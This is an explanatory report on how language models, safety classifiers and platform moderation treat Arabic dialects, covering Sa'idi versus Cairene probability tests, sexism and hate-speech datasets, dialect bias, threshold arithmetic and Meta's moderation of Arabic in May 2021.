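Moroccan in Arabic script again needs slightly fewer tokens than MSA. Arabizi needs the fewest on Claude and Mistral and the most on GPT-4.1. Arimbur and colleagues found a related pattern in South Asian languages. On GPT-4's tokeniser, text in Latin letters took between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the same text in its native script. On GPT-4o's tokeniser, the two counts were nearly equal for most languages. As a tokeniser's vocabulary covers more of a native script, the saving from writing in Latin letters disappears.

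The number of tokens a text takes doesn't reliably show how well a model will handle it. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) compared tokenisers that cut Arabic words into similar numbers of pieces and found that they differed in how well the cuts matched meaningful parts of words, such as roots and endings. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026), Arabic took about 2.4 tokens per word and English 1.5 to 1.6, yet some models' performance on Arabic stayed fairly stable as the questions grew longer and harder. If dialects are at a disadvantage to Modern Standard Arabic, the main reason is probably what models have learned about them rather than the number of tokens.

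### Sa'idi and Cairene Egyptian

Researchers can study what a model has learned by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two versions of a sentence. Eida and colleagues did this for Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt, which many Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated. They compared it with Cairene, the prestigious dialect that usually represents Egyptian Arabic in datasets.

They took sentences from a Sa'idi collection and changed Sa'idi features to their Cairene equivalents, usually one at a time, which gave 134 *minimal pairs*. In one sentence, "I'll tell you" has the Sa'idi future prefix *'ayn*, a throat consonant, while the Cairene version has *h*. They also made a nonsense version of each sentence as a control, in this case with the prefix *d*, which doesn't mark the future in any Arabic dialect. Without the control, a low score for Sa'idi could mean only that the model treats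 it as a typing error.

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. To score a sentence of n tokens, Eida and colleagues added the logarithms of these probabilities and divided by the sentence's length:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Dividing the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens keeps longer sentences from scoring lower just because they are longer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the score is −1.30. If a dialect form lowers the middle probability to 0.01, the score drops to −2.07, and the model is said to prefer the first version.

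Four of the five models ranked the Cairene version highest about 80% of the time and nonsense highest only about 2% of the time. These four included Jais 2, a bilingual Arabic and English model, and NileChat, which has extra training on Egyptian Arabic. When they ranked Cairene first, they ranked Sa'idi above nonsense about 90% of the time, so they had evidently learned to distinguish real Sa'idi forms from nonsense.

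Llama 3.1, a multilingual model from Meta, ranked Cairene highest in 50% of cases and nonsense in 11%, which leaves about 39% for Sa'idi. With 134 pairs, Cairene's lead over Sa'idi is roughly 67 to 52, which could be due to chance.

#### Scores on knowledge tests

Eida and colleagues then checked whether Sa'idi features led to wrong answers. They took three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, one in MSA and two in Egyptian Arabic, and automatically replaced grammatical features in the questions and answers. Changing a single feature from Cairene to Sa'idi altered accuracy by +0.1 to −1.7 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Changing two or more features lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Jais 2 lost accuracy most consistently, while most differences for Llama and NileChat were not statistically significant.

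The single-feature changes were often tiny. In the MSA test, 72% of the altered questions differed only in a shortened form of "in" or "on", which few readers would find confusing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models would handle a question written entirely in Sa'idi. All the models in this part of the study were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and some scored not far above random guessing.

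In the same experiment, the small difference in overall accuracy is a better measure of the disadvantage than the share of questions answered correctly in Cairene but wrongly in Sa'idi. With one feature changed, that share was between 30% and 35% for NileChat, but the model also gave wrong answers in Cairene to between 28% and 32% of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. Most of the changes were therefore inconsistency in both directions.

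#### What a preference shows about harm

Sa'idi is rare in online collections of Egyptian text, so a model that predicts such text well should usually give Cairene forms a higher probability. This difference is therefore not in itself an error. It is more surprising that models also give Cairene forms a higher probability in sentences from a Sa'idi collection, where the context should favour Sa'idi, although some of those sentences may contain few other signs of the dialect.

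The preference can do harm when a system acts on it. A chatbot chooses its words by probability, so it may answer a Sa'idi speaker in Cairene. A keyboard could "correct" Sa'idi words, which would be a representational harm. Some developers discard training text that an existing model assigns a low probability, which could leave even less Sa'idi for the next model. Eida and colleagues didn't test any of these uses. Their knowledge tests come closer to measuring worse service, which is an allocative harm, and the loss on those tests was small. The tests don't show whether a filter would wrongly flag Sa'idi posts, because that requires testing the filter.

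### Does MSA dominate inside models?

Chatbots often reply in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) when someone writes to them in an Arabic dialect. This may be because they internally convert the dialect into something like MSA and work from that. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, tested this idea on five models, using the MADAR sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects. They used 400 sentences per variety for BLOOM and mGPT, and 100 for the other three.

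A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. Sallouh and colleagues first measured how far the varieties formed separate clusters in these numbers. They used *normalized mutual information*, which is 1 if the clusters match the dialect labels exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to them. The score averaged about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM, far lower than for a set of clearly distinct languages. The dialects overlapped heavily, especially neighbouring ones such as those of Rabat and Fes, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart better than chance.

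Overlap alone doesn't show that MSA dominates, just as a family resemblance among cousins doesn't show which of them the others take after. Sallouh and colleagues therefore looked for a pull in one direction. For each token x, they compared how well its representation fitted its own dialect and a competing variety c:

Λ = p(own dialect | x) / p(c | x)

A value below 1 means the token fits the competitor better. If a model processed dialects through MSA, tokens from Cairo, Baghdad and Rabat should all tend to fit MSA better than they fit their own dialects. In BLOOM and mGPT, about 30% of all comparisons fell below 1. This changed little from layer to layer, and the comparisons did not consistently favour any one variety. The researchers also calculated the average share of probability that each variety received from the others' tokens. With 26 varieties, an even split gives each 1/26, or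 about 0.038, and the scores stayed close to that. No variety strongly dominated in the three other models either.

The same method does produce a clear spike in the middle layers when researchers apply it to distinct languages, so it can detect a strong pull, but it might miss a weaker one. The method matches tokens by their position in parallel sentences, which is rough because dialects differ in word order and in how many tokens a word takes. The sentences are all travel phrases, and Sallouh and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

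If they are right, the tendency to answer in MSA probably arises when a model selects output words. MSA makes up a disproportionate share of training data and has consistent spelling, and both would make its words more probable. The results for Llama 3.1 fit this account. Eida and colleagues found that the model gave MSA sentences a higher probability than Egyptian ones, while Sallouh and colleagues found no dominance of MSA in its chat version.

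The overlap could still cause problems. In an earlier experiment cited by Sallouh and colleagues, Elshabrawy and colleagues improved a model's dialect writing by separating its representations of the dialects from those of MSA during training. This suggests a model can have trouble keeping dialects apart from MSA even if it doesn't translate them into MSA.

### Identifying a dialect automatically

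*Automatic dialect identification* labels a text as Egyptian, Moroccan or another variety. Developers usually train a classifier on sentences with known labels. They can use it to send a post to a moderator who knows the dialect, to see which dialects a dataset covers, or to check whether a chatbot has answered in the dialect requested.

Many sentences have no single correct dialect label because dialects share so much vocabulary. The word *wen*, "where", is common in Iraq, appears in the Gulf as *wenak*, "where are you", and is also a Sa'idi form according to Eida and colleagues. A short message with *wen* as its only dialect word could come from any of these places. If the test data list only one correct answer, a classifier that gives a reasonable alternative is scored as wrong. Country labels are also a problem because one country can have several major varieties, as Saudi Arabia does.

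Tools for checking dialect can give very different results for the same text. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) used GlotLID, an automatic language identifier, and a large language model acting as a judge to check whether models wrote in the intended dialect. GPT-5's Egyptian text scored 0.908 out of 1 with GlotLID and 0.962 with the judge, but its Algerian text scored 0.045 and 0.963. GlotLID may be assigning Algerian text to a neighbouring dialect, or the judge's scores may be too high. The researchers compared the judge with human raters on samples from four countries, but not Algeria.

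Another approach is to measure how dialectal a text is without naming the dialect. In 2023, Amr Keleg and colleagues introduced the Arabic Level of Dialectness (ALDi), which runs from 0 for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) to 1 for strongly dialectal text. They trained a model to predict this score, using newspaper articles and readers' comments that people had rated for dialectness. ALDi suits the many texts that mix MSA and dialect, which labeling as one or the other would misrepresent. A developer could also use it to check whether a filter makes more errors as posts become more dialectal.

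Distance from MSA is a poor guide to how well a system will handle a text. An Egyptian post and a Moroccan one can have the same ALDi score even if a system handles the first well and the second badly. The Sa'idi word for "how", *kif*, is spelled like the MSA word, while Cairenes say *izzay*, so a Sa'idi question may look more standard than a Cairene one, although models handle Cairene better. A sentence with *hwaya* could also get a low score because the word looks like MSA, and a model might misread it for the same reason. The scores are probably less reliable for Maghrebi dialects, because the comments came from newspapers in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

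## How hate-speech and safety classifiers are trained, and their errors by dialect

To build a hate-speech classifier, developers collect posts, ask several people to label each one, combine the labels into a single answer and train a model to reproduce that answer. The model gives every new post a score, and the developers set a threshold above which a post counts as harmful. Meta's classifiers for Facebook and the guard models that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs use broadly similar steps. Each step can add errors for speakers of a poorly covered dialect.

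### Collecting posts

Hateful posts are so rare that annotators reading a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Developers therefore look for posts that are likely to be hateful, often by searching for a list of insults and slurs. This finds only posts that contain the listed words and spellings, so a search for Egyptian insults misses most Moroccan ones, as well as contempt expressed in polite words.

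Bazaid and Zubiaga searched by topic instead. For MuDAS, their dataset on sexism, they chose 68 YouTube videos in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic on subjects such as divorce, women's work and inheritance, and downloaded 77,603 comments. A small LLM, Llama 3.1, classified 16.8% of these as sexist. The researchers oversampled the comments it flagged, which made up 41.9% of those the annotators read.

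This saved a lot of labelling, but a comment was less likely to be selected if Llama failed to recognise it as sexist. If Llama misses more sexism in one dialect than in another, the three samples will differ for reasons unrelated to how people in each country talk about women. The dataset also contains a far higher proportion of sexist comments than YouTube does.

### Labelling and the majority vote

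Developers of multi-dialect Arabic datasets commonly assign posts at random to native Arabic speakers, so a Saudi may have to judge a Moroccan joke. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) examined 15 datasets in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* and found that annotators tended to agree less on sentences with higher ALDi scores, meaning those further from Modern Standard Arabic. They recommend giving native speakers of each dialect its most dialectal posts first, because such annotators can be scarce and software identifies the dialect of these posts more reliably.

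In MuDAS, three native speakers labelled every comment in their own dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited annotators by country of residence alone, but some gave very different labels from the rest. They then required annotators to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and live there. They also dropped 739 comments that fewer than two annotators recognised as their dialect, which left 6,731. Among the test comments, ALDi scores had almost no relation to whether annotators disagreed. This fits the idea that some disagreement in other datasets comes from annotators reading unfamiliar dialects.

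Native speakers still disagreed often. On hidden test comments with obvious answers, every annotator was right at least 95% of the time, but all three gave the same label to only 65.9% of the whole dataset. Among the Moroccan annotators, one called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. They had all passed the same checks, so they seem to have had different ideas of what counts as sexist.

Developers usually keep only the majority label. A comment that two of three people called sexist then gets the same label as one that all three called sexist, and a model's prediction is counted as wrong if it matches the third person's label. A different panel of three Moroccans might well have reversed many of these labels. Sentiment datasets, which label text as positive or negative, have the same problem.

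### African American English

The best-known evidence that a classifier can learn from its training labels to penalise a dialect concerns African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive, abusive or hateful language. The tweets had no dialect labels, so the researchers used a model to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

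They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it wrongly flagged tweets in AAE and in what they call White-aligned English.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). This is possible only if the crowdworkers labelled very few of the AAE tweets as harmless. The tweets came from a search for 1,000 terms listed in a hate-speech database, which probably contributed to the low number of harmless labels.

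The false positive rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so they exclude any harmless AAE tweets that the workers labeled offensive. The classifiers' errors are therefore in addition to any bias in the labels.

One likely cause is that the classifiers learned to treat words common in AAE as signs of offence. Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

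If the dialect model counts swearing as evidence of AAE, part of the measured gap comes from that model. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the first classifier on tweets from people who had reported their own race. It was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. This gap is smaller than the one for AAE, but measuring it doesn't require guessing anyone's dialect.

To see whether annotators could do better, the researchers asked new crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who weren't told the likely dialect judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings, compared with 33.1% for workers who were told. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same, so at least part of the penalty for AAE came from how annotators labelled them.

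#### Later work

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). Xia, Field and Tsvetkov reduced it by adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on signs of the dialect (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020). Their method substantially lowered false positives on AAE and hardly affected the detection of hate speech. Resende later tested widely available tools on YouTube comments, tweets and interviews and still found the bias in most of them (*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, 2024).

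Many of these studies, including *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), use the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues, so they may share that model's errors. Blodgett and colleagues object that such papers define "racial bias" in different ways and ignore what linguists have written about AAE and racial hierarchy.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. They argue that what classifiers learn from the data also matters. This is persuasive for AAE but applies less clearly to Moroccan Arabic, which lacks both text and good labels.

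### Three ways of training on disagreement

MuDAS keeps every annotator's label, so Bazaid and Zubiaga could test whether a classifier performs better when it learns from disagreement between annotators. They trained two Arabic encoders, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways.

- *Hard labels* are the usual method, in which the model learns the majority's answer.
- *Soft labels* give the share of annotators who called the comment sexist, so two votes out of three become a target of 0.67.
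- *Per-annotator training* gives the model a separate output for each annotator, and it learns to predict what each of them would say.

Hard and soft labels differ in what they reward. During training, the model tries to minimise a loss, which for one comment is

loss = −[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

Here s is the target and p is the model's probability that the comment is sexist. Suppose two of three annotators called it sexist. With a hard label, s is 1, and raising p from 0.67 to 0.9 lowers the loss from about 0.41 to 0.11, so training pushes the model toward higher confidence. With a soft label, s is 0.67, and the same change raises the loss from about 0.64 to 0.84.

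The choice of method made little difference to the final decisions. For each encoder and test set, macro-F1 varied by at most 0.024 among the three. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but usually moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models seem to have become less confident on all comments, without learning which ones divide people. On the Egyptian test set, AraBERT with soft labels marked 56% of comments as contested when only 25% were, so a platform could not rely on it to choose which posts need a human moderator.

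### Similar scores, opposite errors

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested five LLMs without training them on the dataset. Each received the annotators' definition of sexism and eight labelled examples from the dialect. The table gives macro-F1 for these LLMs and for the encoders trained on hard labels.

| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| AraBERT (encoder) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
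| MARBERT (encoder) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| ALLaM | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Atlas-Chat | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Jais 2 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Fanar | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The last four are Arabic-centred LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Atlas-Chat has extra training on Moroccan Arabic, but it did not clearly perform better in that dialect than expected from its general ability.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders score fairly close to each other but make different kinds of errors. False positives made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the test set, and 42% to 58% of the encoders'. The encoders missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3% to 11%.

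One of the researchers sorted 245 of the errors by type. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist 89 comments that both encoders got right. Of these, 35 were religious advice, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Many of these prescribed roles for women without insulting them, for example by saying that a wife's duty is obedience, or made a sexist generalisation in the middle of a longer story.

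The way the models learned the task probably explains much of this. The encoders were trained on about 1,500 labelled comments per dialect. That was enough to learn that these annotators mostly accept religious advice, but it included few examples of each subtle kind of sexism, so the encoders may have relied on openly hostile words. GPT-5.6 Terra can interpret a polite but demeaning sentence. However, it had only a definition and a few examples, so it relied largely on its earlier training to decide what counts as sexist, and it applied the label more broadly than the annotators did. When the researchers gave it a gender-neutral definition of sexism, it produced even more false positives.

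It is harder to say whether GPT-5.6 Terra is biased against religious content. All three annotators had called 23 of the 35 religious comments harmless, so the model's labels clearly differed from theirs. But nine annotators aged 20 to 31 do not represent three countries, and other Saudis, Egyptians or Moroccans might agree with the model's labels. A platform using the model would still remove ordinary religious discussion that many of its users consider harmless, while one using the encoders would leave women exposed to more contempt.

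### The unexplained weakness on Egyptian

Every LLM scored lowest on Egyptian Arabic, although more data is available for it than for most dialects. Macro-F1 on Egyptian was below the average for Saudi and Moroccan by 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Terra and by 0.09 to 0.17 for the Arabic-centred LLMs. The gap was smaller for AraBERT and absent for MARBERT, which was pretrained on dialectal tweets.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested two explanations for the gap. The first is that the Egyptian test set contains fewer sexist comments and fewer contested ones, which can change macro-F1 even if a model handles every dialect equally well. They calculated that these differences account for at most 0.027 of the gap. The second is that the Egyptian comments were the most dialectal, with a mean ALDi score of 0.75, against 0.60 for Moroccan and 0.49 for Saudi. But within each dialect, GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders made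 hardly more errors on the most dialectal quarter of comments than on the least dialectal quarter.

The models may be worse at Egyptian, or the Egyptian comments may cover harder topics. The Egyptian annotators may also have had a narrower idea of sexism, since they labelled the fewest comments sexist and agreed with one another the most. A narrower standard would mainly lower the scores of models that flag too many comments, and these are the models with the clearest gaps. The encoders would be less affected because they learned the standard from the Egyptian labels.

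The current data cannot settle this, because each dialect had its own annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian annotators relabel some of the comments and annotators from each country judge comments from the other two.

### Does scarce data explain the Moroccan scores?

Zaghouani and colleagues trained models for a different task, classifying the chatbot requests in ArabicDialectSafety. Performance was lowest on Moroccan Arabic. The best model was a version of MARBERT trained on 70% of the requests.

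| Variety | Requests in dataset | Macro-F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1, kind of harm | Accuracy, kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 93% |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 90% |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 88% |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81% |
| All | 24,051 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90% |

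Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that the Moroccan scores are low because the dataset has too little Moroccan Arabic. Elsewhere they say that it has enough, and that the scores are low because the model saw too little Maghrebi Arabic in its earlier, general training.

Scarce data could still explain the Moroccan macro-F1 score of 0.85 on the safe-or-unsafe task. Algerian seems to be evidence against this, since it has less than half as many requests as Moroccan and scores higher on both tasks. But the comparison is unfair on the safe-or-unsafe task, because topic alone separates the safe Algerian requests from the unsafe ones. MSA and Syrian are fairer comparisons, but both have at least twice as much data as Moroccan.

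The score for naming the kind of harm, 0.69, is probably misleading for another reason. The dataset has seven kinds of harm, but no Moroccan requests about adult content. If the classifier put even one Moroccan request in that category, common software would add a seventh class with an F1 of 0 to the average. Six classes averaging 0.80 would then give

0.80 × 6 / 7 = 0.69

This matches the published score but does not prove that the score was calculated that way. Accuracy is 81% for both Moroccan and Algerian, and an empty category cannot distort accuracy in this way.

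Egyptian is a better test of whether a shortage of labelled examples explains the gap in identifying the kind of harm. More than half of the Egyptian requests concern adult content, the easiest category to recognise. The other six categories have only 1,009 Egyptian requests, compared with 2,393 Moroccan ones, yet Egyptian has a macro-F1 of 0.92. The number of labelled examples therefore cannot be the main reason for the gap. A shortage of Maghrebi text in the model's general training would explain it better, because it would affect both Moroccan and Algerian.

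The requests may also differ in difficulty across dialects. A separate team wrote them for each region, except that the Syrian team also wrote the Palestinian ones. If one team used more predictable phrases, its dialect would look easier. A simple classifier that only counts words and letter sequences reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 on separating safe from unsafe requests, so the wording alone is often enough to tell them apart.

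### Setting the threshold

A moderation system flags text when a classifier's score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold means that less harmless text is wrongly flagged but more hateful text is missed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reported serious errors in an audit of five commercial moderation services. In 2024, the team sent about five million English queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw.

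On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Jigsaw's Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. On Civil Comments, whose comments are longer and more explicit, Google's service missed 1.8% of hateful comments and wrongly flagged 58.4% of harmless ones.

Perspective ranked ToxiGen's sentences better than it classified them. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence at random, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. This figure, the *AUC*, would be 50% for a system that guesses. A lower threshold would therefore have caught much more hate, but also produced more false positives. Businesses that use these services usually have to choose a threshold themselves, and Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave them much guidance.

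The researchers also read a sample of the errors and attributed 1% of Google's false positives to dialect, compared with 5% to 7% for the other services. These shares depend on how many dialect posts the datasets contain, so they do not measure how often the services misjudge dialect. A more common cause of false positives was a word such as "gay" or "Jews" in a harmless sentence.

A single threshold is unfair to a dialect whose posts tend to receive higher scores whether or not they are harmful. Developers could correct this with a separate threshold if they can identify the dialect. But no threshold helps when harmful and harmless posts receive similar scores.

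Safety classifiers seem to have a real problem with Arabic. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. They used sentences that look alike but differ in purpose, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the systems did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the researchers work for the company Tuteliq. The team favours detecting harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, but did not test that approach in the paper.

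Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reporting only false positives. A system that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, so speakers of that language will appear to receive the fairest treatment.

### When harmful posts are rare

Differences in classifier performance between dialects can seem small in a test and become much larger on a platform, where most posts are harmless. Suppose that people write 100,000 posts in each of two dialects, that 2% are harmful, and that a classifier works well in dialect A and poorly in dialect B.

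| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of harmful posts caught | 80% | 50% |
| Harmful posts caught | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 980 | 4,900 |
| Precision | 62% | 17% |

Precision in dialect A is 1,600 / (1,600 + 980), or 62%. In dialect B it is 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,900), or 17%, so about five of every six flagged posts are harmless. If the platform removes every post the classifier flags, speakers of dialect B lose five times as many harmless posts as speakers of dialect A, and they also see more abuse. If moderators check the flags first, they must read more than twice as many posts in dialect B to find fewer harmful ones.

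The same classifier would have precision of 99% and 91% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, and both figures look respectable.

Even 2% is higher than the usual share of hate speech. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. The tweets covered eight languages, including Arabic, and four countries where people mainly tweet in English. On average, 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, precision in the example falls to 36% in dialect A and 7% in dialect B.

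The share also varied, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. A classifier with dialect A's error rates in both countries would have a precision of about 14% in Kenya and 58% in India. A difference in precision alone therefore does not show that a classifier handles one dialect worse than another.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested publicly available detectors. They used *average precision*, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 100% if the detector scores every hateful tweet above every non-hateful one. The best detector for Arabic, Perspective, reached 10.2% on the random tweets, 18.7% on earlier academic datasets, and 89.6% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test such systems. Part of this difference arises because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts, and most HateCheck sentences are hateful. But 10.2% is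 still a poor result for moderating real posts.

The best detectors averaged 23.1% on European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. They scored 10.1% on English, even though it has more labelled data than any other language. Across the 12 samples, performance had no significant relation to the amount of labelled data, but it was higher where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76). This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 samples and some had very few hateful tweets, but it gives developers a reason to check which groups their data cover before collecting more.

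Human review would help, but to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with these detectors, moderators would have to read at least 10% of everything people post. If they read 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most of the samples. Platforms may do better because they have private detectors and other information, such as user reports.

The Arabic results combine all dialects. Tonneau and colleagues chose annotators from as many places as they could, but three people annotated all the Arabic tweets, so they must have labelled many in dialects they do not speak. The 10.2% figure could therefore mask large differences between, say, Egyptian and Moroccan users.

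## Moderation of Arabic on Facebook, Instagram and other platforms

After a platform's classifier scores a post, a moderator may review it, and a removal can bring penalties that affect everything else the user publishes. Outsiders know more than usual about this process for Arabic because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid for a study of how it moderates the language. The consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) published the study in 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, and Meta replied in four documents between 2022 and 2025.

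### From a flag to a penalty

Meta's classifiers scan posts for possible rule violations. If a classifier is confident enough, the system can remove the post automatically. Less certain cases go into a queue for human review. Meta orders the queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, as the company explains in *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024). It also deliberately sends reviewers posts that its classifiers handle poorly, and uses their decisions to retrain the classifiers. If a reviewer misreads a dialect, retraining can therefore lead the classifier to repeat the mistake.

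Many of these reviewers work for outside contractors. The moderators Elswah interviewed earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month and had to meet strict targets. One TikTok moderator checked about 170 videos a day and had 20 seconds to a minute for each decision, which leaves little time to look up an unfamiliar word.

When Meta removes a post for breaking a rule, it can also give the account a *strike*. Accumulated strikes lead to penalties, such as a temporary ban on posting or advertising, or the loss of the account. Because of strikes, Meta may also place the user's posts lower in other people's feeds, or show the account in search only to people who type its exact name. In 2021, according to BSR, Meta told users when it had limited their visibility in search but not when it had lowered their posts in feeds. A successful appeal cancels the strike, but users who don't appeal keep it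 even if the removal was a mistake.

Errors at the flagging and review stages multiply. Take the two invented dialects from the previous section, in which a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts in dialect A and 5% in dialect B. Suppose that reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of these flags in dialect A, but 40% in dialect B because many of them don't speak it. The share of harmless posts that lead to a false strike is then

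dialect A: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%

dialect B: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

The classifier's error rate is five times as high in dialect B as in dialect A, and the reviewers' is four times as high, so false strikes are 20 times as common. Someone who writes 100 harmless posts has about a 10% chance of at least one false strike in dialect A and an 87% chance in dialect B. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster, so that a journalist who covers armed groups collects several strikes while someone who posts recipes collects none.

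### Facebook and Instagram in May 2021

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood in East Jerusalem, escalated into 11 days of war between Israel and Hamas, the group that governed Gaza. Many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. In September the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. The consultancy BSR carried out the examination. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, read individual cases and examined internal data.

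It found both over-enforcement and under-enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed posts by Palestinians and Israelis, and it left up incitement against both. Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew seemed to have more under-enforcement. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, which helps explain why its systems detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. On the busiest days the number of cases rose up to tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

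The language with the classifier had more wrongful removals, while the language without one had more abuse left online. A new classifier can increase over-enforcement simply by checking posts that no system had checked before. The usual account of low-resource languages, that speakers suffer because nobody has built tools for them, therefore covers only part of the problem.

BSR identified false strikes as one of the main problems. Some users received several strikes after wrongful removals, which made their accounts harder to find and their posts less visible when activists and journalists most needed an audience.

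In another case, Meta blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. A contractor's employee had copied terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added the hashtag to a block list. Instagram and Facebook users could no longer find posts by searching for it. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published an explanation the next day.

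Many users also said that fewer people were seeing their posts. BSR offered three possible reasons. Penalties may have reduced some accounts' reach. Meta had also lowered the visibility of repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine, whatever their content, to reduce the risk of violence. And two faults on Instagram affected stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. Users who saw a sudden drop in views could not tell which of these had caused it.

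#### How strong the evidence is

BSR had no *ground truth*, a reliable count of how many posts in each language broke the rules. Meta estimated how common violations were for whole markets, such as Arabic, but not for individual countries. BSR could identify wrongful removals, but it could not say how many posts should have been removed. It published no error rates, because it judged that Meta's data were not good enough for detailed disclosure.

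Over-enforcement per user also differs from a false positive rate because it depends on how much people post. Suppose two groups have 1,000 users each, and a system wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts from both. If people in one group write 20 harmless posts each during a crisis and people in the other write five, the first group loses 200 posts and the second loses 50, even though the system is equally accurate for both. Palestinians may well have posted more than usual about the events, so the difference BSR found is stronger evidence of unequal harm than of unequal accuracy.

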